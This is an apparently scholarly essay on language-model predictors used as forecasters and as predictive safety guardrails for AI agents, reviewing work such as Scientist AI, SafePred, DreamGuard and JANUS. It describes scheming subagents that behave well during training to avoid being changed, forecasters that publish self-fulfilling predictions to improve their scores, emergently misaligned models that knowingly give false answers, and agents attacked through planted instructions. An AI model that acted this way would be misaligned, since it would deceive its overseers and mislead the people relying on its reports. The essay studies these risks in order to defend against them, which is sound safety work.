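They think training on text is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and they hope tools for examining a model's internals will help rule this out. In most of their paper, they assume the model really is a predictor and examine what could still go wrong.

Their main worry is that a predictor may start to predict text written by other AI systems. Asked for an essay on the future of AI, a version of GPT-3.5 ended by attributing the essay to "an AI writer". A predictor is more likely to do this when the prompt asks for something people rarely produce. For example, a brilliant game of chess was almost certainly played by a person in 1990, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a machine.

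Suppose AI systems wrote 1% of all policy reports. If one human report in 10,000 is as good as the one the prompt describes, and one AI report in ten is, then the chance that an AI wrote it is

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 91%

A model that reasoned correctly would then mostly predict what an AI would write. If it assigned some probability that such an AI would be hostile, its best prediction could be a report designed to mislead the reader. This could happen even if the model were neither hostile nor especially capable, just as a human researcher would give bad advice if he did his best to write as a malign superintelligence would.

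Hubinger and colleagues consider removing AI-written text from the training data, asking only about the past, and describing worlds in which AI development has stalled, but they find difficulties with each. Another option is to ask only for what a capable person could write. That would suit the benefits office, since a competent civil servant could foresee the lost claims. If human and AI reports were equally likely to be good enough, the chance that an AI wrote the report would stay at 1%.

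A small chance of a hostile author's prediction in each query can become a large one over a long search. Listing 780 events, five at a time, takes 156 queries. If each had an independent 1% chance of producing such a prediction, there would be a 79% chance of at least one. The same model answers every query, so the chances are probably not independent, and the true figure could be much lower. But Sun and colleagues' simulator reads its own earlier events at every step, and a model that recognises its own writing may predict what it would write next instead of what would happen.

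### Forecasts that change the result

A forecaster can also influence events simply because people read its forecasts. Suppose a charity's volunteers run a help desk for people who can't use the online form, and the desk might close this year. If nobody publishes a forecast, the chance of closure is 30%. If the volunteers read a forecast below 50%, most stay and the chance drops to 20%. If they read a higher one, many leave and the chance rises to 95%.

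| Published chance of closure | True chance after publication | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

The honest estimate of a 30% chance of closure becomes wrong as soon as the volunteers read it. Two other forecasts, 20% and 95%, would be accurate because publishing either one would produce the probability it states. A forecaster optimised only for its score would publish 95%, because an almost certain closure is easier to predict than a probable survival. The charity's help desk would then almost certainly close, even though the forecaster had an excellent record and was not trying to harm the charity.

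Hubinger and colleagues warn that highly predictable worlds are not generally good, noting that dead people are easier to predict than live ones. They don't claim that language models act to make the world more predictable. Training on existing text rewards a model neither for considering how its predictions affect the world nor for ignoring those effects.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle, proposed in 2017, removes the incentive. A random device seals some forecasts, say one in a hundred, so that nobody reads them until the outcome is known. The forecaster is scored only on the sealed ones. Its best policy is to answer every question as if nobody will read the answer, so it forecasts 30% for the help desk. At that rate, collecting 100 scores takes about 10,000 forecasts. The forecast also describes what would happen if nobody read it, so a manager who publishes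 the 30% has to allow for the volunteers' reaction.

With a language model, a designer might try to get the same effect by describing a world in which people agreed to ignore the forecast if a certain random number was drawn, and it was drawn. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this. Such a coincidence might lead the model to assign more probability to stranger explanations, such as an AI tampering with the random numbers. People in the imagined world might also be reading forecasts from other, similar models.

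Another problem with scoring is that the office can only score forecasts about closures that go ahead. If the manager keeps the line open because the simulator predicted lost claims, nobody will learn whether that prediction was right. The forecasts that do get scored will therefore tend to be the ones that predicted little harm.

### Whether imitation could produce a schemer

The most worrying possibility is that part of a predictor has its own goals, behaves well in training, and pursues those goals later. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that this is unlikely in a system that learns to imitate people. They first observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had it, so a system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of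 a human.

They then answer six arguments that something inside the imitator might take over anyway. One is that good prediction requires deciding what to think about. A part of the system that decides this, a "subagent", would aim to predict accurately and might realize that controlling the world's resources would help.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the subagent can plan only with its beliefs about what its actions affect. It could believe that they affect only the current calculation, or that they also affect the Earth through the computer it runs on. Both beliefs fit everything that has happened so far, but the second requires an extra link between the subagent's actions and the outside world, which the subagent has never observed. It should therefore adopt the simpler belief, which gives it no reason to interfere with anything outside the calculation.

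In another argument, a subagent understands its situation and imitates people perfectly during training so that training won't alter it. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a subagent would do nothing useful, because some other part of the network must already be working out what a human would do, and the subagent only has to approve the result every time. Training would tend to replace it with a fixed "yes", or put its parameters to better use. They admit that their reply isn't conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built. The reply is harder to make if the same parameters do both jobs, although they think a version of it still holds.

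When Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter agreed with the conclusion but rejected the opening argument. The commenter argued that people may have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, not because they didn't want to, so human history is weak evidence about an imitator with far greater abilities. Another commenter replied that most people lose interest in more wealth and power once they have a lot, and that a good imitator would too. The first commenter doubted this, and thought that imitators would be safe mainly because they would not be very powerful.

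The argument falls short for the benefits office because it uses human behaviour as its standard. People don't usually exterminate one another, but they do slant forecasts to suit their employers, and a perfect imitator of office forecasters would do the same. The argument also stops applying if developers later train the imitator to succeed at long tasks. Cohen and Hutter themselves consider sufficiently capable long-term planners a serious danger.

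### A predictor designed to be disinterested

A developer could try to train a model that is unlikely to form aims, instead of checking an existing one for them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could forecast what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence, which deals with self-fulfilling forecasts in much the same way as keeping forecasts sealed.

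One of its uses would be as a predictive guardrail for AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks it if the risk is too high. The 2026 paper compares the risk with the risk of doing nothing:

excess = log[ p₁ / (1 − p₁) ] − log[ p₀ / (1 − p₀) ]

Here p₁ is the probability of harm if the system acts, and p₀ is the probability if it abstains. The system abstains when the excess is above a threshold α. If an action raises the probability from 1% to 3%, the excess is 1.12, so the system would abstain if α were 1 but act if α were 1.5.

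An action that raises the probability from one in a million to three in a million has almost the same excess, 1.10. The formula has no term for severity, so whoever sets the threshold must decide whether the harm is bad enough to justify blocking an action over such a tiny risk. Someone also has to define the harm. If the definition covers physical injury but not lost benefits, the guardrail will let the office close its telephone line. Bengio and colleagues write that the decision depends on "our risk tolerances", which leaves the value judgments to the people who use the system. The predictor still has to understand the definition well enough to apply it to new cases.

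To keep the predictor disinterested, developers train it on a fixed set of data and may not select or reward a version of it for the effects of its forecasts. If they later record what happened, they may use the record only as ordinary data for a new round of training.

The other concerns how the data are written. If a council states in a press release that most callers prefer the online form, the training data record that the council made this claim, and the predictor has to estimate from all the evidence whether it is true. This is supposed to stop the predictor from repeating what people usually say, which is the reporter problem again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved it, because a network might hold beliefs that it never expresses in words. The data record moral claims in the same way. They might record that a person called torture wrong, and the predictor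 can learn from this without taking a moral position.

Their main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

They group all possible predictors by how well each would score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. To illustrate with my own figures, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and they expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards this. These arguments are plausible, but the strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on the actual values of R and C.

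The theorem does not cover honest mistakes or harms that a single wrong answer could cause. It therefore would not cover a predictor that reported 3% instead of 5% to one manager, whatever the reason for the error.

The 2025 paper had no equations, so the formal definitions and the theorem are real progress. But the 2026 paper still only lists requirements for converting raw text into suitable data, without giving a finished algorithm. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the predictor with other, partly independent controls, which seems sensible because the predictor's safety depends on so many assumptions.

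### False answers after bad training

Experiments on models that picked up bad behaviour by accident give some idea of how a simulator with the wrong disposition might report facts. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class.

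The retrained model also gave more false answers to factual questions, in some cases even when its instructions told it not to lie. Training might have damaged the model's knowledge, or the model might have kept the knowledge and given false answers anyway. Betley and colleagues found that the rate of false answers depended heavily on the instructions. Changing the instructions should not restore lost knowledge, so this suggests misreporting, at least for simple facts.

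*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later OpenAI paper, supports the same reading. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with a "toxic persona", and could make a model behave worse or better by strengthening or weakening it. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. That is very little text to relearn a large body of facts from, though the researchers measured behaviour rather than knowledge. The model may have been playing a character who gives bad answers, which wouldn't require a plan to deceive anyone.

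These results are a reason not to use just any knowledgeable model as the simulator. A model can know the answer and still give a false one, and its developers may not have intended or noticed the change that caused this. False statements about capital cities are easy to catch, but a manager can't look up how many callers will stop claiming.

The designer can at least ask the simulator about past closures with known results and vary the stated purpose of the question. In one version, the designer tells it that the answer will decide whether an office closes its phone line, and in another that the answer is for a history of the benefits system. The facts about the callers are the same in both, so the estimates should match. If the estimate of lost claims drops whenever a decision depends on it, something other than the evidence is affecting the forecast. Bengio and colleagues note that some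 models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, so passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it.

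## Training the simulator with safety rules or without them

A developer who can't be sure what aims a simulator has picked up can at least tell it what to look out for. Several research groups did this in 2026 when they built predictive guardrails for AI agents, which use a language model to operate other software by clicking buttons or running commands. One guardrail brings in human values through the predictor's instructions, another through a second stage of its training, and a third through the reward for its forecasts.

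The benefits office might need such a guardrail if it asked an agent to replace the telephone number on its website with a link to the online form.

### Rules in the predictor's instructions

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that use a computer through its screen. In its example of a delayed harm, an agent changes a computer's main version of Python, a programming language, to get one project running. The project works, but other services that relied on the old version break, and fixing them may require reinstalling the system.

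The predictor is a language model. Its prompt contains the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. The model writes down what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, then names any policies the action would violate. A fixed function φ turns the set of violated policies, V, into a risk score:

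r = φ(V)

The action goes ahead if r is at or below a threshold, which is 0.7 in the published cases. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

The model makes its prediction and its verdict from a single prompt, which lists the policies as input to the prediction. The prompt also includes an instruction to look for "safety-relevant changes", such as new permissions or exposed data. The policies can therefore affect which consequences the model writes down and how it judges them.

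Chen and colleagues tested the system on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, where agents may misbehave or come across planted instructions, and 84 from WASP, where attackers plant instructions on web pages. GPT-4o was the agent and Qwen3-Max, a large commercial model, was the predictor. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guardrail that checks actions against written policies without predicting their consequences.

| Safeguard | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: finished task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: finished task |
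|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Policies shown to the agent | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

On WASP, showing the agent the policies without any forecasting accounts for 34.5 points of the 42.8-point improvement in compliance. The agent finishes its work far more often with the full system, but much of that gain may come from the system's advice on what to do instead. The experiments don't test a predictor that forecasts without access to the policies and passes its forecast to a judge that has them. The policies also came from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the guardrail had information about what the tests would penalise.

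The evidence on delayed harm is weaker than the headline result suggests. OS-Harm has 44 tasks with long-term risks, and the unguarded agent already complied with the safety rules in 41 of them. SafePred fixed the other three. The paper reports a 35% success rate for SafePred on these tasks, but 35% of 44 isn't a whole number. The overall and short-term results imply 25%, or 11 tasks, which is one more than the agent finished without a guardrail.

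Replacing the underlying model made a large difference. With the two best predictors, compliance reached 98–99% and task success reached 35–38%. Two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reached only 92–93% compliance and 19–23% task success without further training. Chen and colleagues explain that these models lacked knowledge of what actions lead to and often labeled reasonable exploration high-risk. They had the same policies in their prompts, so a written rule evidently helps only if the predictor can identify the situations the rule covers.

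The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 1,400 predictions from stronger models. It reached 23% task success and 94% compliance, with at most two more compliant tasks out of 100 than the untuned models. Its training examples also came from OS-Harm, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks. The small model was also trained on the stronger models' verdicts, so it may have learned what they consider dangerous as well as how to forecast.

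### Safety labels after ordinary prediction

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, argue against predicting first and leaving the risk to a separate judge. They warn that a predictor that hasn't been trained to preserve signs of danger may leave out evidence the judge needs. This is the problem of omission again, and it is especially pressing for their system because its predictor has only a small, fixed amount of space to describe the situation.

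The predictor outputs numbers rather than sentences. A language model converts the task, each observation and each proposed action into lists of 2,560 numbers. A much smaller network keeps a running summary of these lists and predicts what the summary will be after the action.

Training has two stages. The network first learns from recorded runs to predict the next observation, without any safety labels. It then learns to produce two scores, one for whether the proposed action is itself hazardous and one for whether the run is heading towards a hazard. If the first hazard is k steps away, the target for the second score is

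exp( −(k − 1) / 1.5 ), for k = 1, 2 or 3

The step just before the hazard therefore gets a target of 1, the one before that 0.51, and the one before that 0.26. Earlier steps get 0. This second stage adjusts the parts of the network that describe the predicted situation, but not the core that carries the summary from one step to the next.

The guardrail blocks an action if the immediate score passes one threshold, and holds it if a combined score, which includes recent warnings, passes another. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by choosing how many false alarms to tolerate on safe runs, which is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described.

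The system was trained on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which harmless-looking steps add up to a violation. On runs it had not seen, it caught 96.3% of the unsafe ones and flagged 3.7% of the safe ones. These percentages are consistent with 27 runs of each kind, with one unsafe run missed and one safe run flagged. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it caught 74–77% of unsafe runs and flagged 10–29% of safe ones. Each decision took about 0.025 seconds, over 400 times faster than SafePred in the same tests.

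In a live trial with GPT-5.1 as the agent, the system prevented harm in 35 of 48 dangerous cases, compared with 32 for the best competing system and 9 with no guardrail. With the system, the agent finished 47 of 52 harmless tasks, two fewer than without a guardrail.

The researchers removed the training stages one at a time to find out what each contributes, and tested each result on ASSE-Security, a benchmark covering threats such as data leaks and planted instructions.

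| Version | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Stopped before the first hazardous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| Without ordinary prediction | 100% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Without safety training | 64.1% | 2.4% | 9.8% |

Without the first stage, the guardrail raises the alarm about nearly everything, so learning how runs normally unfold is a great help in recognising danger. Without the second, it catches fewer unsafe runs and catches them later. But it also raises far fewer false alarms, so it may simply be slower to sound the alarm. A standard measure from signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two groups apart from the readiness to raise an alarm:

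d′ = z(share of unsafe runs caught) − z(share of safe runs flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The complete system scores 0.75 + 1.29 = 2.04, and the version without safety training scores 0.36 + 1.98 = 2.34, so by this measure the second version distinguishes dangerous runs slightly better. The calculation assumes bell-shaped scores with equal spread and ignores timing, so it doesn't prove that safety training is useless. A fairer comparison would lower the second version's threshold until both versions produced the same number of false alarms.

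The paper also doesn't explain how the version without safety training produces risk scores. An untrained scorer would be unlikely to catch 64% of unsafe runs while flagging 2.4% of safe ones, so this version was probably trained on safety labels in some way, perhaps only in its final scoring layers.

### Forecasts rewarded for helping the verdict

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one 8-billion-parameter model to both forecast and judge an agent's behaviour. Given the user's instruction and the run so far, the model first writes three to six factual sentences about what the agent will probably do next. It is instructed not to use words such as "harmful" and to leave all judgement to the next step. The same model then reads the forecast under a different prompt and labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and only the "unsafe" label stops the agent.

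The prompts keep prediction and judgement apart, but the training joins them. For each example the model writes eight forecasts and eight verdicts on each forecast, and the reward for a forecast is

(1 − λ) · similarity + λ · usefulness

Similarity compares the forecast with a summary of what happened next. Usefulness is the average score of the eight verdicts, which depends mostly on whether they were correct. Xiong and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which weights the two equally. Suppose one forecast scores 0.8 for similarity and 0.4 for usefulness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. The rewards are 0.60 and 0.75, so training favours the second forecast even though it is less accurate.

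The model learned from 75,180 examples taken from simulated runs, with labels and summaries by GPT-5.5. Across four benchmarks, it cut the average rate of successful attacks from 39.7% to 7.1%. The rate fell most on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans by computer-using agents, from 84.2% to 7.5%. The best competing method reached 32.3% there. On AgentDojo, the only benchmark where the researchers also measured performance on harmless tasks, the agent completed 68.0% of them both with and without the guardrail.

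The researchers also trained or ran the model in several altered forms. The attack rates here are averages over three of the benchmarks.

| Version | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 68.0% | 7.2% |
| Given a summary of the true future | 68.0% | 5.2% |
| Not trained to forecast | 52.6% | 14.9% |
| Forecasts rewarded only for similarity | 35.1% | 14.5% |
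| Forecasts rewarded only for usefulness | 39.2% | 12.9% |
| Forecasts and verdicts trained separately | 63.9% | 25.4% |

The separately trained version let through the most attacks, which appears to count against Sun and colleagues' claim. Much of the increase came from LPS-Bench, where the attack rate rose to 48.4%, but the rate also nearly doubled on the other two benchmarks. However, this version also let through more attacks than the one that never learned to forecast. Accurate forecasts shouldn't make a competent judge worse, so the judge may not have learned to interpret them. The paper gives few details of the separate training. The researchers also trained each version only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance.

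Rewarding forecasts only for their similarity to a summary is arguably a better test of a predictor without values, because the judge still learns from the forecasts it will receive. That version also did badly. However, its target wasn't neutral, because GPT-5.5 wrote each summary to describe how the risk unfolds. A model that learned to match the summaries was therefore also learning which events someone concerned with safety would mention.

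### What the safety information improves

Safety information could make forecasts more accurate, but none of the three papers compares the accuracy of forecasts made with and without it. There is little reason to expect a large effect, since a rule against deleting files doesn't indicate whether an agent is about to delete one, unless the agent has read the rule and is trying to obey it.

Training with safety rules could instead direct the predictor towards the consequences that matter. The results from JANUS fit this explanation best. Dropping the reward for similarity raised the attack rate from 7.2% to 12.9% and sharply reduced the number of harmless tasks completed. Dropping it would have made little difference if the forecasts were only disguised verdicts. The best forecasts seem to be both true and relevant. They might still contain hints that only their own judge has learned to interpret,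 such as a phrase that always precedes an "unsafe" label. A developer could check by giving the forecasts to a person or an unrelated model, because a relevant fact should help any competent judge.

The third possibility is that safety rules mostly improve the verdict rather than the forecast. SafePred's results on WASP suggest this, since the policies helped so much without a forecast. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that safety gains can persist even when the predictions are corrupted. DreamGuard's figures don't separate the effect of better forecasts from that of a greater readiness to intervene.

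The case for telling a predictor what matters is reasonable, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of doing so. They also offer no evidence that the predictor needs to share human values.

### Harms that no rule names

A predictor can apply a safety policy without sharing the concern behind it, just as a clerk can enforce a dress code he thinks is silly. But someone who shared the concern might also notice a case that complies with the policy's wording but defeats its purpose.

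Suppose the agent at the benefits office is about to remove the telephone number, and the policies forbid exposing passwords, obeying planted instructions and straying from the task. SafePred's predictor might correctly predict that some callers will no longer be able to claim benefits. But no policy covers this harm, so V is empty, the risk score is 0 and the agent removes the number.

Chen and colleagues include a general policy that requires every action to serve the user's task. It catches problems that no specific rule describes. In their published cases, it stopped one agent that kept repeating the same useless clicks and another whose repair of a security flaw would have broken the program. But here the task is to remove the number, so an agent that hesitated for the callers' sake would violate the policy.

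The office could add a policy against harming members of the public. The predictor would then need to know what counts as harm, which is the same problem the checklists had. Chen and colleagues report that their system can fail when a policy is ambiguous, even if it predicts the future accurately.

JANUS has a broader standard, since its judge has to consider whether a run would advance a harmful, illegal or "otherwise unsafe" request. The meaning of those words depends on the model's original training and on GPT-5.5's labels. The training examples cover malicious users, planted instructions, and agents that make mistakes such as exceeding their authority. An honest manager's lawful request that hurts people outside the conversation doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

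Training on more rules may not fill the gaps. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small guardrail model whose score on a benchmark of written policies rose from 64.78 to 70.26 after its developers added policies from that benchmark to its training. The improvement on two other benchmarks was minor, so the model had learned mainly about the kind of policy it was trained on.

Training the predictor to share human values wouldn't guarantee better coverage either, because developers would have to teach those values through examples, labels and rewards, which have the same gaps.

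### When the rules change

Suppose a new law requires public offices to keep a telephone line. An office with a separate forecaster would only have to change the judge's rules, because the forecast of how callers behave would still be correct. SafePred comes close to this because someone can add the new rule to its prompt, but the small model trained under the old policies might not apply it well. DreamGuard would need new labels and would have to repeat its second stage, but it could keep the first. JANUS might need retraining for both its forecasts and its verdicts, because the old labels also shaped what the forecasts mention.

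An image guardrail trained on one set of safety rules can fail badly under another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained models under one of five policy levels and tested them under all five. A model that learned from examples at one extreme called everything safe and scored 0% on the other four levels. Reinforcement learning on the same data transferred better, so the failure was partly due to the training method.

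The opposite approach works in at least one physical setting. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a robot safety filter that receives a picture of the forbidden situation during use. The filter recognised a new forbidden region between two old ones, while three filters with built-in regions all failed to do so. This is encouraging for separation, although an object's position on a table is much easier to specify than a harm to claimants.

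Developers can also vary the rules during training, so that a model learns to apply the rules it is given instead of memorising one set. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a guardrail whose operator can narrow, widen or add to its rules at the time of use. The training data in *AdaGuard* (2026) include cases where only a permission or threshold changes and cases where only the events change. These systems judge events and don't forecast them, but the same kinds of cases would make a good test for a simulator. Changing only the rules should change the verdict. If it also changed a forecast, such as the estimate that 5% of callers will stop claiming, the rules would be distorting that forecast.

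Separation also makes mistakes easier to diagnose. If a forecaster predicts that an agent will email a spreadsheet to an outsider and the agent doesn't, the forecast was wrong. If the agent does send it and the office doesn't mind, the forecast was right and the rule needs changing. A guardrail that outputs only a number doesn't show which of these mistakes occurred. In one of DreamGuard's published cases, an agent that has to replace a vulnerable software package reads several internal files and then contacts PyPI, the public Python package site. The risk score jumps from 0.007 to 0.921 and the guardrail holds the action, which matches the label. But the score doesn't show whether the network predicts that internal information will leak or has only learned that annotators tend to mark outside requests as hazards. The office could check a predicted leak by looking at what the request contains.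 It might well disagree with the annotators' judgment, since contacting PyPI is an ordinary part of updating a package.

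## Testing whether the predictions improve safety

A guardrail that blocks nearly every action will prevent harm even if its forecasts are useless, and an accurate forecast may not prevent harm, because the agent can ignore it. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested separately how a forecast enters an agent's decision, whether the forecast is right, and whether the agent acts on it.

### Optional advice and enforced checks

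Zhao and colleagues ran the same agents without predictions, with optional advice and with an enforced check. With optional advice, an agent can ask a predictor about an action it is considering, but it doesn't have to follow the prediction. The enforced check blocks any action whose predicted risk is too high and makes the agent propose another, as SafePred, the guardrail from Chen and colleagues, does.

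The digital tasks came from a benchmark in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which has 210 jobs in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and office work. The requests are harmless, but an agent can break rules while carrying them out. Hidden checks record whether it uses a forbidden tool, opens a file unrelated to the job, or passes information to someone who shouldn't have it. The physical tasks came from IS-Bench, a set of simulated household jobs such as cleaning an electric fan.

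Four models acted as agents, and each also made its own predictions. These are their scores on the digital tasks, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety: no prediction | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: no prediction | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
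| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The enforced check in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* improved safety for all four models, a better result than the title might suggest. But GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed less of their work. Averaged across the models, the check also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as running without prediction.

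The household results were mixed. With the enforced check, the share of runs that finished the job with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM, and barely changed for the other two. Some of the variation in these tasks is unrelated to forecasts. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice in them, yet its share was 27.5% without a predictor and 22.0% with one available. Either chance or the mention of the tool caused the difference.

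Zhao and colleagues also kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and replaced its predictor with Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The enforced check then raised safety by 2.7 and 3.7 points, compared with 8.3 when Qwen predicted for itself. Optional advice lowered safety with all three predictors. This is the closest these experiments come to swapping one simulator for another, but the predictors differ in developer, training and knowledge, as well as in any values they have. The separate baselines for each predictor give some idea of the noise. Without predictions, the same agent scored 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4.

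### Accurate predictors that miss the danger

The researchers tested the forecasts themselves on recordings of earlier runs. They gave the predictor a run up to a certain point, along with the agent's next action. The predictor had to determine whether that action, or a specified later one, would be risky and which rules it would break. The later action could be as far ahead as the sixth in the digital tasks and the third in the household tasks.

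Some models were accurate overall but missed many of the risky actions. This can happen whenever most actions are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky. A predictor that calls everything safe is right 95% of the time but catches none of the risky actions, so its recall is zero. A predictor that catches 40 of the 50 but raises 100 false alarms has a recall of 80% and would be far more useful to a cautious judge, even though it is right only 89% of the time. The simulator with the best overall accuracy could therefore be the one that misses the most harm.

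Recall often fell when the predictor had to predict beyond the current action, though not for every model. The predictor is given the current action, but to judge a later one it also has to predict what the agent will see and do before then.

The scoring probably makes this decline look somewhat worse than it is, because each label applies to one exact action. Suppose an agent will publish a document containing private names at its third action, but the predictor expects this at the fourth. The scoring counts a missed risk at the third action and a false alarm at the fourth, even though the warning would have been useful. A fairer test for long forecasts would accept a warning within a range of steps.

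### What the safety rules contributed

The part of the study most relevant to Sun and colleagues' claim varied the safety rules that the predictor could read. Some predictors received the full rules for the task. Others received rules that the researchers had extracted from separate training examples or, in the household tasks only, general advice about home safety. The rules that defined a violation stayed the same.

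In the household tasks, predictors with only the extracted rules or the general advice were especially likely to have high accuracy but poor recall. The full rules could improve recall and helped predictors identify which rule an action would break, but they did not always produce the highest overall accuracy. In the digital tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's recall in judging the current action was highest when it had the full rules and predicted the risk directly, without writing out the intervening steps.

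Predictors are better at finding risks when given a written list of what counts as a risk. This supports the view that a simulator needs information about what the judge values. It doesn't show that the simulator has to share those values, since the predictors got this information from the list.

The result is weaker evidence about a simulator that only describes events, because these predictors also had to give a verdict. A predictor might correctly predict that an agent will publish a document containing people's names, but not know that the rules forbid this. The benchmark would count that as a missed risk, but a separate judge could read the forecast and apply the rule. To find out whether rules improve the forecast itself, researchers would have to score the description of events separately from the verdict.

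The full rules also didn't stop recall from falling for later actions. In the digital tasks, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall for every later action than for the current one, whichever rules it had.

### What happened when the predictions were wrong

Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the feedback from the enforced check. In one version, they replaced the predictor's explanation with irrelevant text, such as "This workspace contains several folders and documents." Compared with normal feedback, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose 3.5 points to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

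The irrelevant text replaced only the explanation, and the system still used the original forecast to decide whether to block the action. The agent was therefore stopped at the same kinds of action but wasn't told what was wrong, which probably explains why it finished less of its work. The same applies to the versions with no explanation, damaged text or filler. These experiments test whether the agent needs the explanation, not whether the system needs the forecast, so they don't show that the predictions were useless. The gain of 3.5 points is also not much larger than the two-point spread between Qwen's baselines.

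Only one version reversed the verdict itself, so the system blocked actions it predicted were safe and allowed those it predicted were risky. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the prediction with the result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment. Each entry below lists safety first and task completion second.

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
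|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Result from a copy of the environment | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

All three agents got their best safety scores when the predictions were inverted. Most proposed actions look safe, so a system that blocks the safe-looking ones blocks nearly everything, and an agent that does so little rarely breaks a rule. A high safety score is therefore evidence that the predictions were right only if the agent also got its work done.

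Liu and colleagues' original benchmark partly deals with this by multiplying the safety score by a weighted average in which task completion counts for 70%. A rough version, multiplying Qwen's safety by its completion, gives 0.64 without predictions, 0.70 with normal predictions, 0.64 with irrelevant explanations and 0.12 with inverted predictions. On this measure, normal predictions do best, and a meaningful explanation helps.

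Trying the action in a copy gives the agent a nearly perfect forecast of the action's immediate result. Compared with normal predictions, this made little difference to safety for Qwen and GLM, but it raised Gemini's safety score by 10 points and its task completion slightly, so at least one agent benefited from better forecasts. None of the three became completely safe, partly because a correct forecast of one action doesn't prevent a mistake later in the job.

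### Agents that ignore or misread a simulation

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, also used exact copies of the environment as simulators. Nine models had to cross a frozen lake on a grid, push boxes into place, find their way around a house and move objects with a robot arm. Before acting, a model could try a move in the copy and see the result.

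With this option, the average success rate fell for six of the nine models, rose by one or two points for two, and stayed the same for one. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulation in 99.6% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average success was lower on every task than without the simulator.

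Qian and colleagues found that agents went wrong by misreading the simulation results or by planning repeatedly without making progress. They also found that more simulations were associated with lower success. This doesn't prove that simulating causes failure, because a difficult task could make an agent both simulate more and fail more often. The researchers suspect that agents too often use the simulator to confirm a single plan, and recommend comparing several possible plans instead.

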